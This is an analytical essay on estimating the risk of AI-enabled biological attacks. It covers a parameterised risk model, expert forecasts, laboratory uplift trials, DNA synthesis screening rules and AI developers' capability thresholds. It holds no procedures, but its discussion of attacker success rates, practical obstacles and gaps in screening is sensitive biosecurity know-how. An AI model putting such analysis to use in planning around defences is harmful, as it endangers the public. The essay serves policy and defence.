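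To estimate how many people have the required education and money, Righetti multiplied the number of Americans who earn each degree every year by the number of graduating classes still of working age, then estimated what fraction could afford at least $10,000 of equipment. Scaling up to the whole world gave about 100,000 biology PhDs, which Righetti raised to 150,000 after checking private sources. The figures are rough, but this is one of the two parameters for which Righetti rates the available evidence as high.

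**Laboratory success** is the share of people who could make a known virus in a working laboratory if neither the police nor anyone else interfered. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought that even a biology PhD would struggle outside their speciality, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources. In an earlier study, 12 experts put the chance at 0–5% for novices and 55–75% for highly skilled people. A larger survey implied about 1% for STEM graduates and 11% for PhDs.

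The risk also depends on how long people keep trying. Using terrorist case studies and forecasts, Righetti estimated that of those who put in a month's work, about a third would continue for three months and 8% for a year. Righetti checked these estimates against how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. In the survey, 85% of the successes expected among STEM graduates came from the few who would persist for at least six months. AI would therefore have to help people succeed before most of them gave up to greatly increase the number of successes.

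**Practical obstacles.** People who could succeed in a well-equipped laboratory might still fail to obtain materials, set up their own laboratory, avoid detection or release what they had made. There is no direct data on how often this would happen, so Righetti used reference classes, which are sets of past events similar enough to suggest a rate. In one database of terrorists who tried to get chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, 10 of the 48 individuals who sought biological weapons got them. Righetti also considered high-value heists, where 5 of 23 failed, and plots against US presidents, where 2 of 32 injured the target. These comparisons differ so much that they mainly rule out extreme estimates.

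The published figures for this parameter are also inconsistent. Righetti's text gives 50% for people without PhDs, while the tables give 26% or 33%. The summary tables label the row as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but the calculation uses it as the share who would get through.

**Intention.** Righetti estimates that about 3 in 10 million capable PhDs and about 3 in 100 million capable STEM graduates would try to make such a weapon in any year. In the case studies, roughly two people in 30 years might have pursued an epidemic if they had been able to. Attempts to assassinate US presidents gave a rate about ten times higher. Some forecasters gave answers so high that Righetti suspected they had misunderstood the question.

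Public records may miss plots that failed early or that the police did not disclose. For one toxin, the records suggest about 0.3 incidents a year in the United States, but some experts told Righetti that more than ten people actually intended to use it. Intentions also change with the news and what other attackers do, so a 30-year average may be a poor estimate for next year.

**Escalation and deaths.** A virus that somebody made and released might still not spread. Righetti puts the chance of an epidemic at 20% but withheld much of the reasoning because it was sensitive, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. In the larger survey, answers to a related question clustered near the two extremes.

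Righetti estimated the number of deaths from studies of natural pandemics, which are plentiful. But a few enormous pandemics dominate the average. Most of the estimates Righetti compared averaged between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, and leaving out events that killed more than 100 million people lowered that range to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Righetti also rates this evidence as high, which seems generous because no one has ever deliberately caused a pandemic.

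### Why the table doesn't multiply out

Righetti treated each parameter as a range and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picked a random value from every range, multiplied the values, and repeated this 100,000 times. The headline figures of 0.15% and 1.0% are medians, the middle results of all those runs, so multiplying the table's figures together won't reproduce them. The ranges in brackets contain 90% of the runs.

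When ranges are lopsided, the middle result can be quite different from the product of the best guesses. Suppose two parameters are each equally likely to be 1, 2 or 30. Each has a median of 2 and an average of 11, so multiplying the medians gives 4 and multiplying the averages gives 121. But the middle of the nine possible products is 30. Righetti's ranges are much wider than this on some parameters, and the simulation also adds up three groups of people.

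### If AI helps with the laboratory work and the planning

Righetti's scenario begins with two hypothetical test results. In one, a randomised trial finds that 11% of STEM graduates with AI can complete the entire laboratory procedure within three months, compared with 1% of those without it. In the other, AI helps STEM graduates write attack plans that experts rate 7 out of 9. The RAND teams with only the internet averaged about 3.5 on that scale.

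The yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, with a 90% range of roughly 1,000 to 305,000. Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion a year. These figures assume that nobody adds new safeguards in response. If AI also helped people find more dangerous viruses, the chance would be 1.3% and expected deaths would reach 52,000.

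The improvement in planning doesn't change any number in the table. Righetti assumes that better planning would help people overcome practical obstacles, but that a drop in their average ability would roughly cancel this out. If AI gets many more people through the laboratory work, they will on average be less capable than the few who would have managed without it, and so more likely to fail later. The assumption is sensible, but no study has measured either effect, and the two may not be the same size.

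The increase in risk also depends on changes that neither test would measure. Righetti assumes that a system able to help STEM graduates this much would also double the success rate of PhDs, and that twice as many capable STEM graduates would try once their chances were better. When Righetti raised only the STEM graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10%, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. When only the share who would try was raised, to one in a million, expected deaths stayed below 33,000. Both changes together took them above 100,000.

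The number of people able to make a virus rises about elevenfold in the scenario, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold. The gap is probably because most of the newly capable people are not biology PhDs, and Righetti thinks they are much less likely than PhDs to try.

Both ranges include 0.15–1.4%, but this overlap doesn't mean that AI might make no difference in the model. Much of the uncertainty is about things the two scenarios share, such as how rare the intention is. If the intention were ten times rarer in every group than Righetti thinks, both estimates would fall tenfold and the second would still be about seven times the first. The sevenfold increase is therefore more reliable than either percentage, although it still depends on Righetti's assumptions about how AI changes ability and intention.

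### What the reviewers thought

Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. They could also override the model with an overall judgement. One of the experts was Kathleen Vogel; she and Ouagrham-Gormley had interviewed former weapons scientists.

| | Today | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
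| All reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Experts only | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) |

The reviewers' median answers look close to Righetti's, but the reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's reasoning, which may have pulled their answers towards it. The reviewers also disagreed a lot, which the medians don't show. On several parameters, some of them gave ranges that didn't overlap. The experts expected AI to increase the number of capable people to 350,000, about a third of Righetti's figure.

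The reviewers became less certain with each stage of the calculation. Their median range spanned a factor of about 10 for the number of people, about 100 for the chance of an epidemic, and about 1,000 for expected deaths.

### What the studies of AI can tell the model

Laboratory trials are directly relevant to only one of the six parameters, the share of people who could do the laboratory work. In the Cambridge trial, novices with AI completed the three core tasks no more often than those without it. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, so a gain of 10 points looks unlikely for mid-2025 models. But Righetti's hypothetical trial lasts three months instead of eight weeks, and participants must complete one continuous procedure rather than separate tasks. The real trial is therefore only indirect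 evidence about whether those models could have produced the scenario's result.

Planning studies help estimate part of the parameter for practical obstacles. Anthropic's later trials used different grading schemes from RAND's, so they don't show whether newer models have reached the score of 7 out of 9 that Righetti specified.

Statistics can narrow down how many people have the education and money needed, and historical pandemics give some idea of how many people could die. Estimates of intention and escalation rest mostly on judgement. Righetti thinks government agencies with private information could improve the estimate of intention, but no trial with volunteers can show how many people would want to use a weapon.

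### Forecasts before and after the laboratory trial

Researchers can also connect test results with risk by asking people what they would conclude from a result before it is known. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, put such questions to 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. According to a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert estimated a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants didn't expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

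The institute later surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the Cambridge trial, which Active Site ran. Their median forecast of the risk in 2028 was again 0.3%, even though AI had already met the condition that was expected to raise it to 1.5%. The two surveys involved different people, and the later one also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Some participants may not have known about o3's result. Still, the comparison suggests that what people say they would believe after a test result doesn't reliably predict what they, or others like them, believe once it arrives.

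The forecasters also expected novices to do much better in the laboratory than they did. The median forecast was that 12% would complete the three core tasks with only the internet and 27% with AI as well. The actual results were 6.6% and 5.2%. Superforecasters were the most accurate, at 8% and 16%, and virologists the least, at 30% and 40%. The groups were small, and the differences between them weren't statistically significant.

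The virologists seem to have underestimated how hard the work would be for beginners, much as former weapons scientists did when Ouagrham-Gormley first questioned them. Their errors contrast with Donoughe's argument that scientists exaggerate how hard their knowledge is to pass on.

Three months later, the Forecasting Research Institute told participants the results and surveyed 65 of them again. Their median estimate of the risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Nearly half didn't change their answers and nine people raised theirs, so the trial had only a modest effect on their views. The answers also became more similar, but this doesn't show that they became more accurate, because the participants had seen each other's forecasts.

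The institute also asked participants to suppose that a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. This fivefold uplift roughly doubled the median forecast of the outbreak risk, from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half the novices succeeded, the median forecast rose to 1.3%.

The risk can reasonably rise by less than the uplift because the forecast covered both accidents and attacks, and included states and trained scientists as well as novices. If a third of the original risk rose fivefold and the rest stayed the same, the total would be about 2.3 times as high, which matches the forecast. Nobody asked the participants to divide up the risk this way, so the calculation shows only that their answers are coherent.

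After seeing the results, participants expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. In these surveys, forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve on a written test and overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory, so it's hard to know whether their current forecasts are too high or too low.

Estimates of AI's effect also depend on what else might stop an attack. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a virus. With stronger safeguards on AI models and compulsory checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA, the estimate fell back to 0.4%. An uplift trial with the safeguards switched off can't measure this reduction.

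### The case against putting numbers on deliberate attacks

Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails by watching many valves, but the risk of a terrorist attack is harder to estimate this way because a terrorist may change plans after learning which defences are strong. The US Department of Homeland Security faced this objection after its 2006 assessment of bioterrorism, which ranked 28 biological agents using a tree of probabilities supplied by experts. An analysis in the National Academies review of that work called the use of fixed probabilities for an intelligent adversary's decisions "an untenable paradigm". It proposed modelling the contest in steps instead, where the government chooses its defences first and the attacker then responds.

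The National Academies review also pointed out that the rankings depended on assumptions at each of the model's many steps, so a precise-looking result can hide a long series of guesses. Righetti's model is much smaller, which makes the guesses easier to see. But it still uses a fixed rate for intention, so it doesn't show what an attacker would do if a government made one route harder.

Forecasts of rare events are also almost impossible to check. If the true chance of an epidemic were 0.15% a year, the chance of seeing none in 50 years would be about 93%. If it were 1.0% a year, the chance would still be about 61%. Fifty years without one would therefore do little to show which of Righetti's two scenarios is right. Righetti acknowledges this difficulty, and that experts on nuclear terrorism have reached very different conclusions from similar models.

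Assessments can also use categories instead of probabilities. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* assigns systems to risk tiers but describes the tiers as a heuristic for coordinating governance, not a validated scoring system. Categories avoid false precision, but whoever rates a system "high risk" still has to judge how many people might misuse it and how likely they are to succeed, and readers may find it harder to see where they disagree with those judgments.

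Righetti defends using numbers mostly because they make such disagreements visible. Someone who thinks the estimate of intention is absurd can change it in an online version of the model and see how much the result changes. Two people might find that they agree about AI but that their estimates about terrorists differ by a factor of ten. Righetti recommends using the result alongside qualitative evidence rather than basing a decision on it alone.

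The Royal Society took a similar view in 2009, recommending that assessors combine several kinds of risk assessment and pay particular attention to modelling intent. Righetti's numbers seem most useful for comparing scenarios and finding weak assumptions. They are much less suitable for telling a government that the risk is 1.0% rather than 0.3%, because both figures are well within the model's range. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes existing attempts at such estimates in AI as "nascent and diverse", with many limited to measuring capabilities on particular benchmarks.

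### Can multiplication represent integration?

Ouagrham-Gormley's objection that success at separate stages may not add up to a weapon is fatal to a model that multiplies probabilities taken from a separate test of each stage. Suppose half the people who try each of two stages succeed. If the same people pass both, the chance of completing both stages is 50%. If success at one is independent of success at the other, it is 25%. If what people produce at the first stage is never good enough for the second, it is zero. Separate tests would give the same results in all three cases.

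Multiplying the chances of success at two stages gives the right answer if the second is the chance among people who have completed the first stage and must use what they produced. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* defines its probabilities this way. Problems with integration then lower the chance of success at the later stage, so they don't need a separate parameter. Hardly anybody has measured these conditional chances, though, and even the Cambridge trial kept its tasks separate.

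Righetti deals with part of the problem. People who can do difficult laboratory work are probably also more capable or persistent than average, so Righetti raised the estimate of their chance of overcoming practical obstacles, as several reviewers had asked. Because this adjustment was a judgement about people's ability, it covers the first of the three cases above much better than the last, in which able people produce something that the next stage can't use.

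The hypothetical trial in Righetti's scenario would test more of participants' ability to combine laboratory steps, because they would have to complete the procedure from beginning to end. It wouldn't test how well they could combine that work with finding premises, staying hidden and carrying out the later stages. The model uses one percentage for all of those, so an assessor can't tell which of them AI is helping with. It also accounts for groups that return to an earlier stage after a failure only through an overall success rate.

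These omissions matter less for Righetti's lone attackers than for a large programme, where communal and organisational knowledge is more important. Applying the same six numbers to something like the Soviet programme would be a mistake, because its factory at Stepnogorsk succeeded only after the weapon's designers came to help.

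## From assessments to targeted policy

An assessment can guide policy without reliably estimating the risk of an attack. If it shows which steps of the weapons development process AI helps with and what still stops people, governments or companies can target specific steps.

The best stage for a policy to target may be different from the one where AI helps. Suppose AI doubles a group's chance of completing the laboratory work but has no effect on its access to materials. If the stages are independent, a measure that halves the group's chance of obtaining materials returns its overall chance of success to its original level. Policymakers can therefore look for the stage where a measure works best and does the least harm to legitimate research. They still need to understand the rest of the process, because a measure does nothing against a group that can skip the targeted stage, and AI might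 later weaken the obstacle they are relying on.

RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, which describes a 2025 workshop in Paris, says that scientists and policymakers still don't fully understand how capable the leading models are or how much biological harm they could enable. This makes it harder to develop preventive measures.

### Measures at each step

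*Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024), a toolkit from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists policy options beside the steps they would affect in a two-phase process. In the first phase, a person forms an idea, gathers information and makes a plan. In the second, they obtain materials, do the physical work and release the result.

Some of the measures apply before anyone uses a chatbot. People may be less likely to pursue a biological weapon if they expect to fail or be caught, so Batalis suggests improving disease surveillance and the methods for tracing a pathogen to its source. Safeguards on AI models apply to the planning phase, and Batalis supports them as one tool among several. In the physical phase, the Federal Select Agent Program controls who in the United States may possess, use or transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, whether or not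 they have used AI.

Batalis also found that, apart from the Select Agent Program, the main US rules for overseeing biological research applied only to federally funded work, which left a large gap. Nobody has clearly defined which outcomes count as concerning, either, which makes it hard to design or test safeguards.

The toolkit covers laboratory accidents as well as attacks. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that assessments have focused too much on deliberate misuse. AI is likely to bring more people into biology and let them attempt more ambitious experiments, some in places with little safety training. Better laboratory safety would reduce accidents and could also prevent some misuse, so the case for it doesn't depend on how many people want to attack.

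### Disrupting expertise and integration

Ouagrham-Gormley wants governments to concentrate on the hardest parts of past weapons programmes, acquiring expertise and making the stages work together. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues that governments already have good tools for this. Export controls can be useful even if they don't stop every purchase, because mismatched equipment also delays a programme.

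Export controls are weaker if a weapons programme can buy from a country that has none. Ouagrham-Gormley therefore wants to expand the US State Department's export control assistance programme (EXBS) and projects under United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep non-state groups from getting weapons of mass destruction.

She also wants members of the Biological Weapons Convention to agree on a way to verify compliance, including on-site inspections. Inspections could help even if they caught no one, because in Iraq, the Soviet Union and Aum Shinrikyo, the threat of an inspection or police activity could be enough to make people stop work, move equipment or destroy documents.

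These measures work better against a large programme than against a lone attacker, who may import very little and has no facility that a treaty inspector would visit. AI could also make them less effective. If a model helped staff adapt badly matched equipment, export controls would cause less delay, and an assessment that looked only at the design of a biological agent would miss this.

Ouagrham-Gormley wants any rules for AI to be based on continuing observation of how scientists use it, though she doesn't consider the technology harmless. Without such observation, she warns, governments may restrict useful technology and pay for ineffective programmes, as they did with several biosecurity projects after the September 11, 2001 attacks.

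She sets a higher standard of evidence for AI rules than for her own proposals. Her case for export controls and inspections rests on a few historical programmes, and nobody has measured how much either would slow a group with a modern AI system. A better argument for both is that they would be useful however much AI turns out to help such a group.

### Different measures for different actors

In August 2026, RAND researchers led by Steph Guerra published a report with nine measures for preventing an AI-enabled biological attack. According to *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026), the measures limit access to dangerous information, disrupt access to materials, detect signs of misuse, or deter people from trying.

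The report matches these measures to six kinds of actor, from an individual or small group with few resources to a state whose AI and biological research are close to America's. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), restricting information and materials may stop a lone person with little training. A state can mostly get what it needs, but it has more to lose from retaliation or exposure and is easier to deter. Ideologically driven groups tend to be fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter.

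This partly answers the question of whose process an assessment should study. If AI mainly helps novices, restricting information and materials becomes more valuable. If it mainly helps state scientists, better ways of tracing an attack to its source may matter more. Preparation can also deter attacks, since an attack is less attractive if the target can contain the outbreak quickly. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) is named after this idea.

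RAND's report covers only events at least about ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic. This is a reasonable way to focus on the worst cases, but the measures that work best against them may not work best against a smaller attack, which a less capable group might find easier to carry out.

The nine measures are meant to overlap, so that one catches what another misses. If three measures each stop half of all attempts and work independently, one attempt in eight gets past all of them. If all three tend to miss the same attempts, as many as half could get through. An assessor would need to test the measures together to know which case is closer to the truth.

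RAND also recommends pooling warning signs from AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies. Suppose one person in a million is planning an attack, and three organisations have each seen a different warning sign that is ten times as common among attackers as among other people. One sign raises the chance that a person is an attacker to about one in 100,000. If the signs are independent, all three together raise it to about one in 1,000. Investigators would have far fewer people to check, but nearly all of them would still be innocent, so sharing the information would harm innocent people's privacy.

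Some of the measures could slow research. Guerra told Owens that openly available biological tools and data are more worrying than those drug companies keep private. She proposes tiered access so that legitimate scientists can still use the data most relevant to misuse. Several measures would be weaker if the United States acted alone, and the hardest would take more than four years to build.

In January 2026, RAND and the organisation Helena brought 22 people together for two days to devise measures for different parts of the risk chain, including AI models, supply chains and gaps in governance. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo et al., 2026) reports that the participants also identified who would be responsible for each measure and how it might fail. The workshop produced proposals and early plans, but no evidence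 that the measures work.

The disagreement with Ouagrham-Gormley is narrower than it looks. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) lists among its priorities both filters for biological tools and better enforcement of existing protections on materials and equipment. She could support better enforcement without accepting that AI has changed the threat.

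### Screening synthetic DNA

Companies that make synthetic DNA can check whether an order contains sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and whether the customer has a legitimate use for the order. This screening happens just before a digital design is turned into physical DNA, so it can stop someone who planned with AI, someone who used a textbook, or an AI agent that did the design itself.

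The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* argues for compulsory screening of DNA orders across the whole market, including private customers, with checks on who is ordering and reports to the authorities about customers who fail them. It also recommends licences for sensitive laboratory equipment. Its argument starts from the claim that AI can substitute for tacit knowledge that once took decades to acquire. Ouagrham-Gormley disputes this claim, but screening would be worthwhile even if she is right, because someone who already has that knowledge may still need the DNA.

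The United States has recently adopted a partial measure. As NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains, the White House issued a national policy on November 5, 2026, fifteen months after the deadline in an executive order. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to use certified suppliers to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, as well as benchtop synthesizers, which are machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. Suppliers must screen orders, verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

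The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards and test whether screening works, which should be more reliable than letting suppliers vouch for themselves. Researchers who break the rules could lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

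The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers may choose to screen everybody, but the policy doesn't require them to. NTI wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law covering every supplier. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that in June, scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials also called for compulsory screening.

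Scientists cautiously welcomed the November policy. Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The US issues new rules on synthetic DNA"), quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University, who considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. But he points out that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University sees screening as one measure among many and would put more resources into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

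Other governments are working on similar rules. The European Commission has included screening in a biotechnology bill, according to the US advocacy group ARI (2026). *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) also describes efforts in the United Kingdom and New Zealand. Hopkins thinks US requirements could spread screening further without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep their American customers.

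Trials of AI provide almost no evidence of how much difference screening makes. The Cambridge trial, for example, didn't test screening because the researchers supplied the materials. Experts surveyed expected screening and stronger AI safeguards to reduce the risk substantially, but this was only their opinion, and the survey asked about the two measures together. NIST's tests should show how often suppliers catch a dangerous order, but not how many attackers would have needed to place one.

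### How developers act on test results

AI companies can act faster than governments because they control access to their own models. They act mainly by deciding in advance which levels of ability, called capability thresholds, require stronger safeguards.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, concerns giving people with basic technical backgrounds help with known weapons. According to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the higher one, CB-2, concerns whether a model could replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need to design and deploy a new weapon.

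Designing and deploying a weapon covers most of the development process, but the company's tests cover only parts of it, such as designing sequences or writing plans. Somebody has to judge whether success on those parts would amount to the ability the threshold describes. The review also notes that the assessment depends heavily on studies that people have to run, which are slow to repeat for every new model.

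gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk* argues that a threshold defined by a finished weapon also biases decisions towards "not crossed", and recommends intermediate warning levels. A model that became much better at helping with one difficult stage might then trigger some extra protection before anyone could show that it helped with every stage.

Anthropic has applied safeguards without proof that a model crossed the threshold for them. It concluded that Claude Mythos 5 met CB-1 but not CB-2, yet applied protections for both. It had similarly given Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards as a precaution. This caution means outsiders can't predict from the threshold alone what the company will do.

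Anthropic's latest release shows how a company can tailor safeguards to users as well as models. In November 2026 it released one underlying model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to the announcement, Fable is generally available with strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply to use Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September models describes the same arrangement.

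Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that when the company first divided a model this way in June, the general version sent certain biology requests to a less capable model. How much protection this gives depends on the marginal risk. Sending a dangerous request to the weaker model withholds the help that worried the company if only the stronger model can solve the problem, but achieves little if the weaker model helps nearly as much.

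The arrangement is better suited to stopping an anonymous novice than a trained scientist at an established institution. Most of the people in the five cases Anthropic published in September were in the second group, so the company has to check applicants carefully before it gives them the less restricted version. Honest scientists without a suitable organisation behind them may also lose access to useful abilities, such as protein design, that pose no danger in their work.

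Thresholds like these also bind only the company that adopts them. The Belfer Center report therefore proposes that the government define the safety results it wants and license private auditors to check that developers achieve them. RAND's *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2026) extends the idea to biological tools, many of which come from universities. Its "if-then" framework links specific hazardous abilities to policy responses, including preparations governments can make before a tool has those abilities.

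### Acting early or waiting for evidence

Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, give the most forceful recent argument against acting on worst-case scenarios. Arnold has worked on US arms control compliance and Mauroni on chemical and biological defence. They accept that concerns about AI "may be valid", but until a proper threat assessment supports those concerns, they don't want a hypothetical threat to displace existing ones, such as Russia's use of a chemical weapon in Ukraine.

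They describe a cycle that has repeated since the September 11 attacks, in which people from outside the field publicise frightening scenarios, policymakers respond to the loudest voices, and the government is unprepared for the weapons its adversaries actually use. The US budget for chemical and biological defence has been roughly flat for 20 years. If officials add more imagined weapons to the list of threats, the same money has to cover all of them.

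This objection is strong against expensive new defence programmes but weaker against DNA screening, which takes little from the military budget and protects against ordinary misuse too. Arnold and Mauroni's demand for evidence from real incidents is also difficult to meet for a threat that is supposed to be new. Waiting until there were enough AI-assisted attacks to study would mean taking precautions too late to protect the victims of those attacks.

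Raj Panjabi (2026) takes the precautionary side in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, arguing that voluntary safeguards aren't enough and that governments need clear triggers for action before a crisis. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* concedes that AI is still well short of designing novel organisms easily, but warns that this may be closer than it seems. It recommends low-cost, high-return measures.

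The best argument for starting early is that some measures take years to prepare. If a laboratory trial in 2027 found a large uplift, and a government only then began work on a measure that takes four years, the measure would be ready in 2031. AI developers would have released many more models by then. Waiting for the result makes more sense for a safeguard that a company can add in a week.

How much evidence a policy needs also depends on its cost. Righetti valued the extra deaths in one hypothetical AI scenario at about $100 billion a year. A measure that prevented 1% of those deaths would be worth $1 billion a year, or $10 million if Righetti's figure were a hundred times too high. Very uncertain evidence can therefore justify a cheap measure, but not one that costs billions or holds back a lot of medical research.

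A company can loosen a filter that turns out to block too many harmless questions, but it can't take back a model it has released for download, so the case for precaution is stronger for such releases than for most other decisions. In practice, though, restrictions can long outlast the reason for them, so a rule should have a date by which somebody must review the evidence. The new screening policy calls for a review at least every four years, which is slow compared with the pace of AI.

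Ouagrham-Gormley's and Panjabi's positions are partly compatible. Governments could now adopt cheap measures that work with or without AI, start preparing those that take longer, and impose costly restrictions on AI only if they see results they have specified in advance. Writing those results down would be important, because forecasters' views after the Cambridge trial didn't match what others had said they would conclude if AI improved. Ouagrham-Gormley and Panjabi would still disagree about who should bear the burden of proof for the costly restrictions, and more data can't settle that.

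### Who could assess the whole process

No single organisation has all the evidence. AI companies have unreleased models, detailed test results and records of use. Intelligence agencies know more about who wants a weapon, and DNA suppliers see suspicious orders. The people who understand production and the later stages best may be former weapons scientists or government specialists who can't discuss their work.

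The National Academies or the National Institutes of Health, which Ouagrham-Gormley suggests, would suit a study of scientists using AI because both have close ties to researchers. Neither is an obvious place to combine that study with intelligence about hostile groups. An AI developer could run the tests, but it has a commercial interest in the results and can't see how people use its competitors' models.

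A government body with security clearance, such as a national laboratory working with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation or the UK AI Security Institute, could combine more of the evidence. It would need people who know about weapons as well as AI, and Arnold and Mauroni warn that the United States is losing them. The Trump administration has taken steps to shrink or close several offices that dealt with these weapons, including parts of the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI.

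Public data are also short of funding. The University of Maryland keeps a database of attempts by violent groups to use chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The US government stopped funding it in 2024, and the team still collects data but can't afford to maintain the database. Arnold and Mauroni suggest that private companies pay for work like this. Funding the database would be a cheap way for an AI company to improve estimates of how often groups try to use these weapons and where they fail, provided the company had no control over the findings.

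Secrecy can make an assessment safer but can also reduce its quality. Arnold and Mauroni argue that too much secrecy stifles debate with scientists and industry, and leaves analysis so abstract that almost any scenario can seem plausible. A classified assessment therefore needs reviewers who have full access and didn't write it, including at least one who doubts its conclusion.

Assessors can still publish which model they tested, who took part, what the comparison group could use, how many people succeeded and how wide the confidence interval was. Readers can judge a study much better with these details. They also need to know, in general terms, which stages the study covered and which it left out. Assessors can share all of this without revealing the test questions, the procedures or what would have corrected a failed attempt.

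Even a summary of some results can be too specific to publish. Sentinel Bio's *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) sets 2030 targets for more than 80% of DNA suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Sentinel Bio also wants to preserve "strategic ambiguity", so that nobody can easily learn which suppliers might let a dangerous order through. Publishing the overall pass rate would let the public see whether policy was working, but a list of the suppliers that failed could help an attacker.

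Partial disclosure has its own problems. Kaelber (2026) observes in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that Anthropic's five cases intensified the debate over whether to slow AI down, although the published details weren't enough to show what the users intended. An independent reviewer with access to the full records could have stated how strong the evidence was in each case without naming a person, pathogen or institution.
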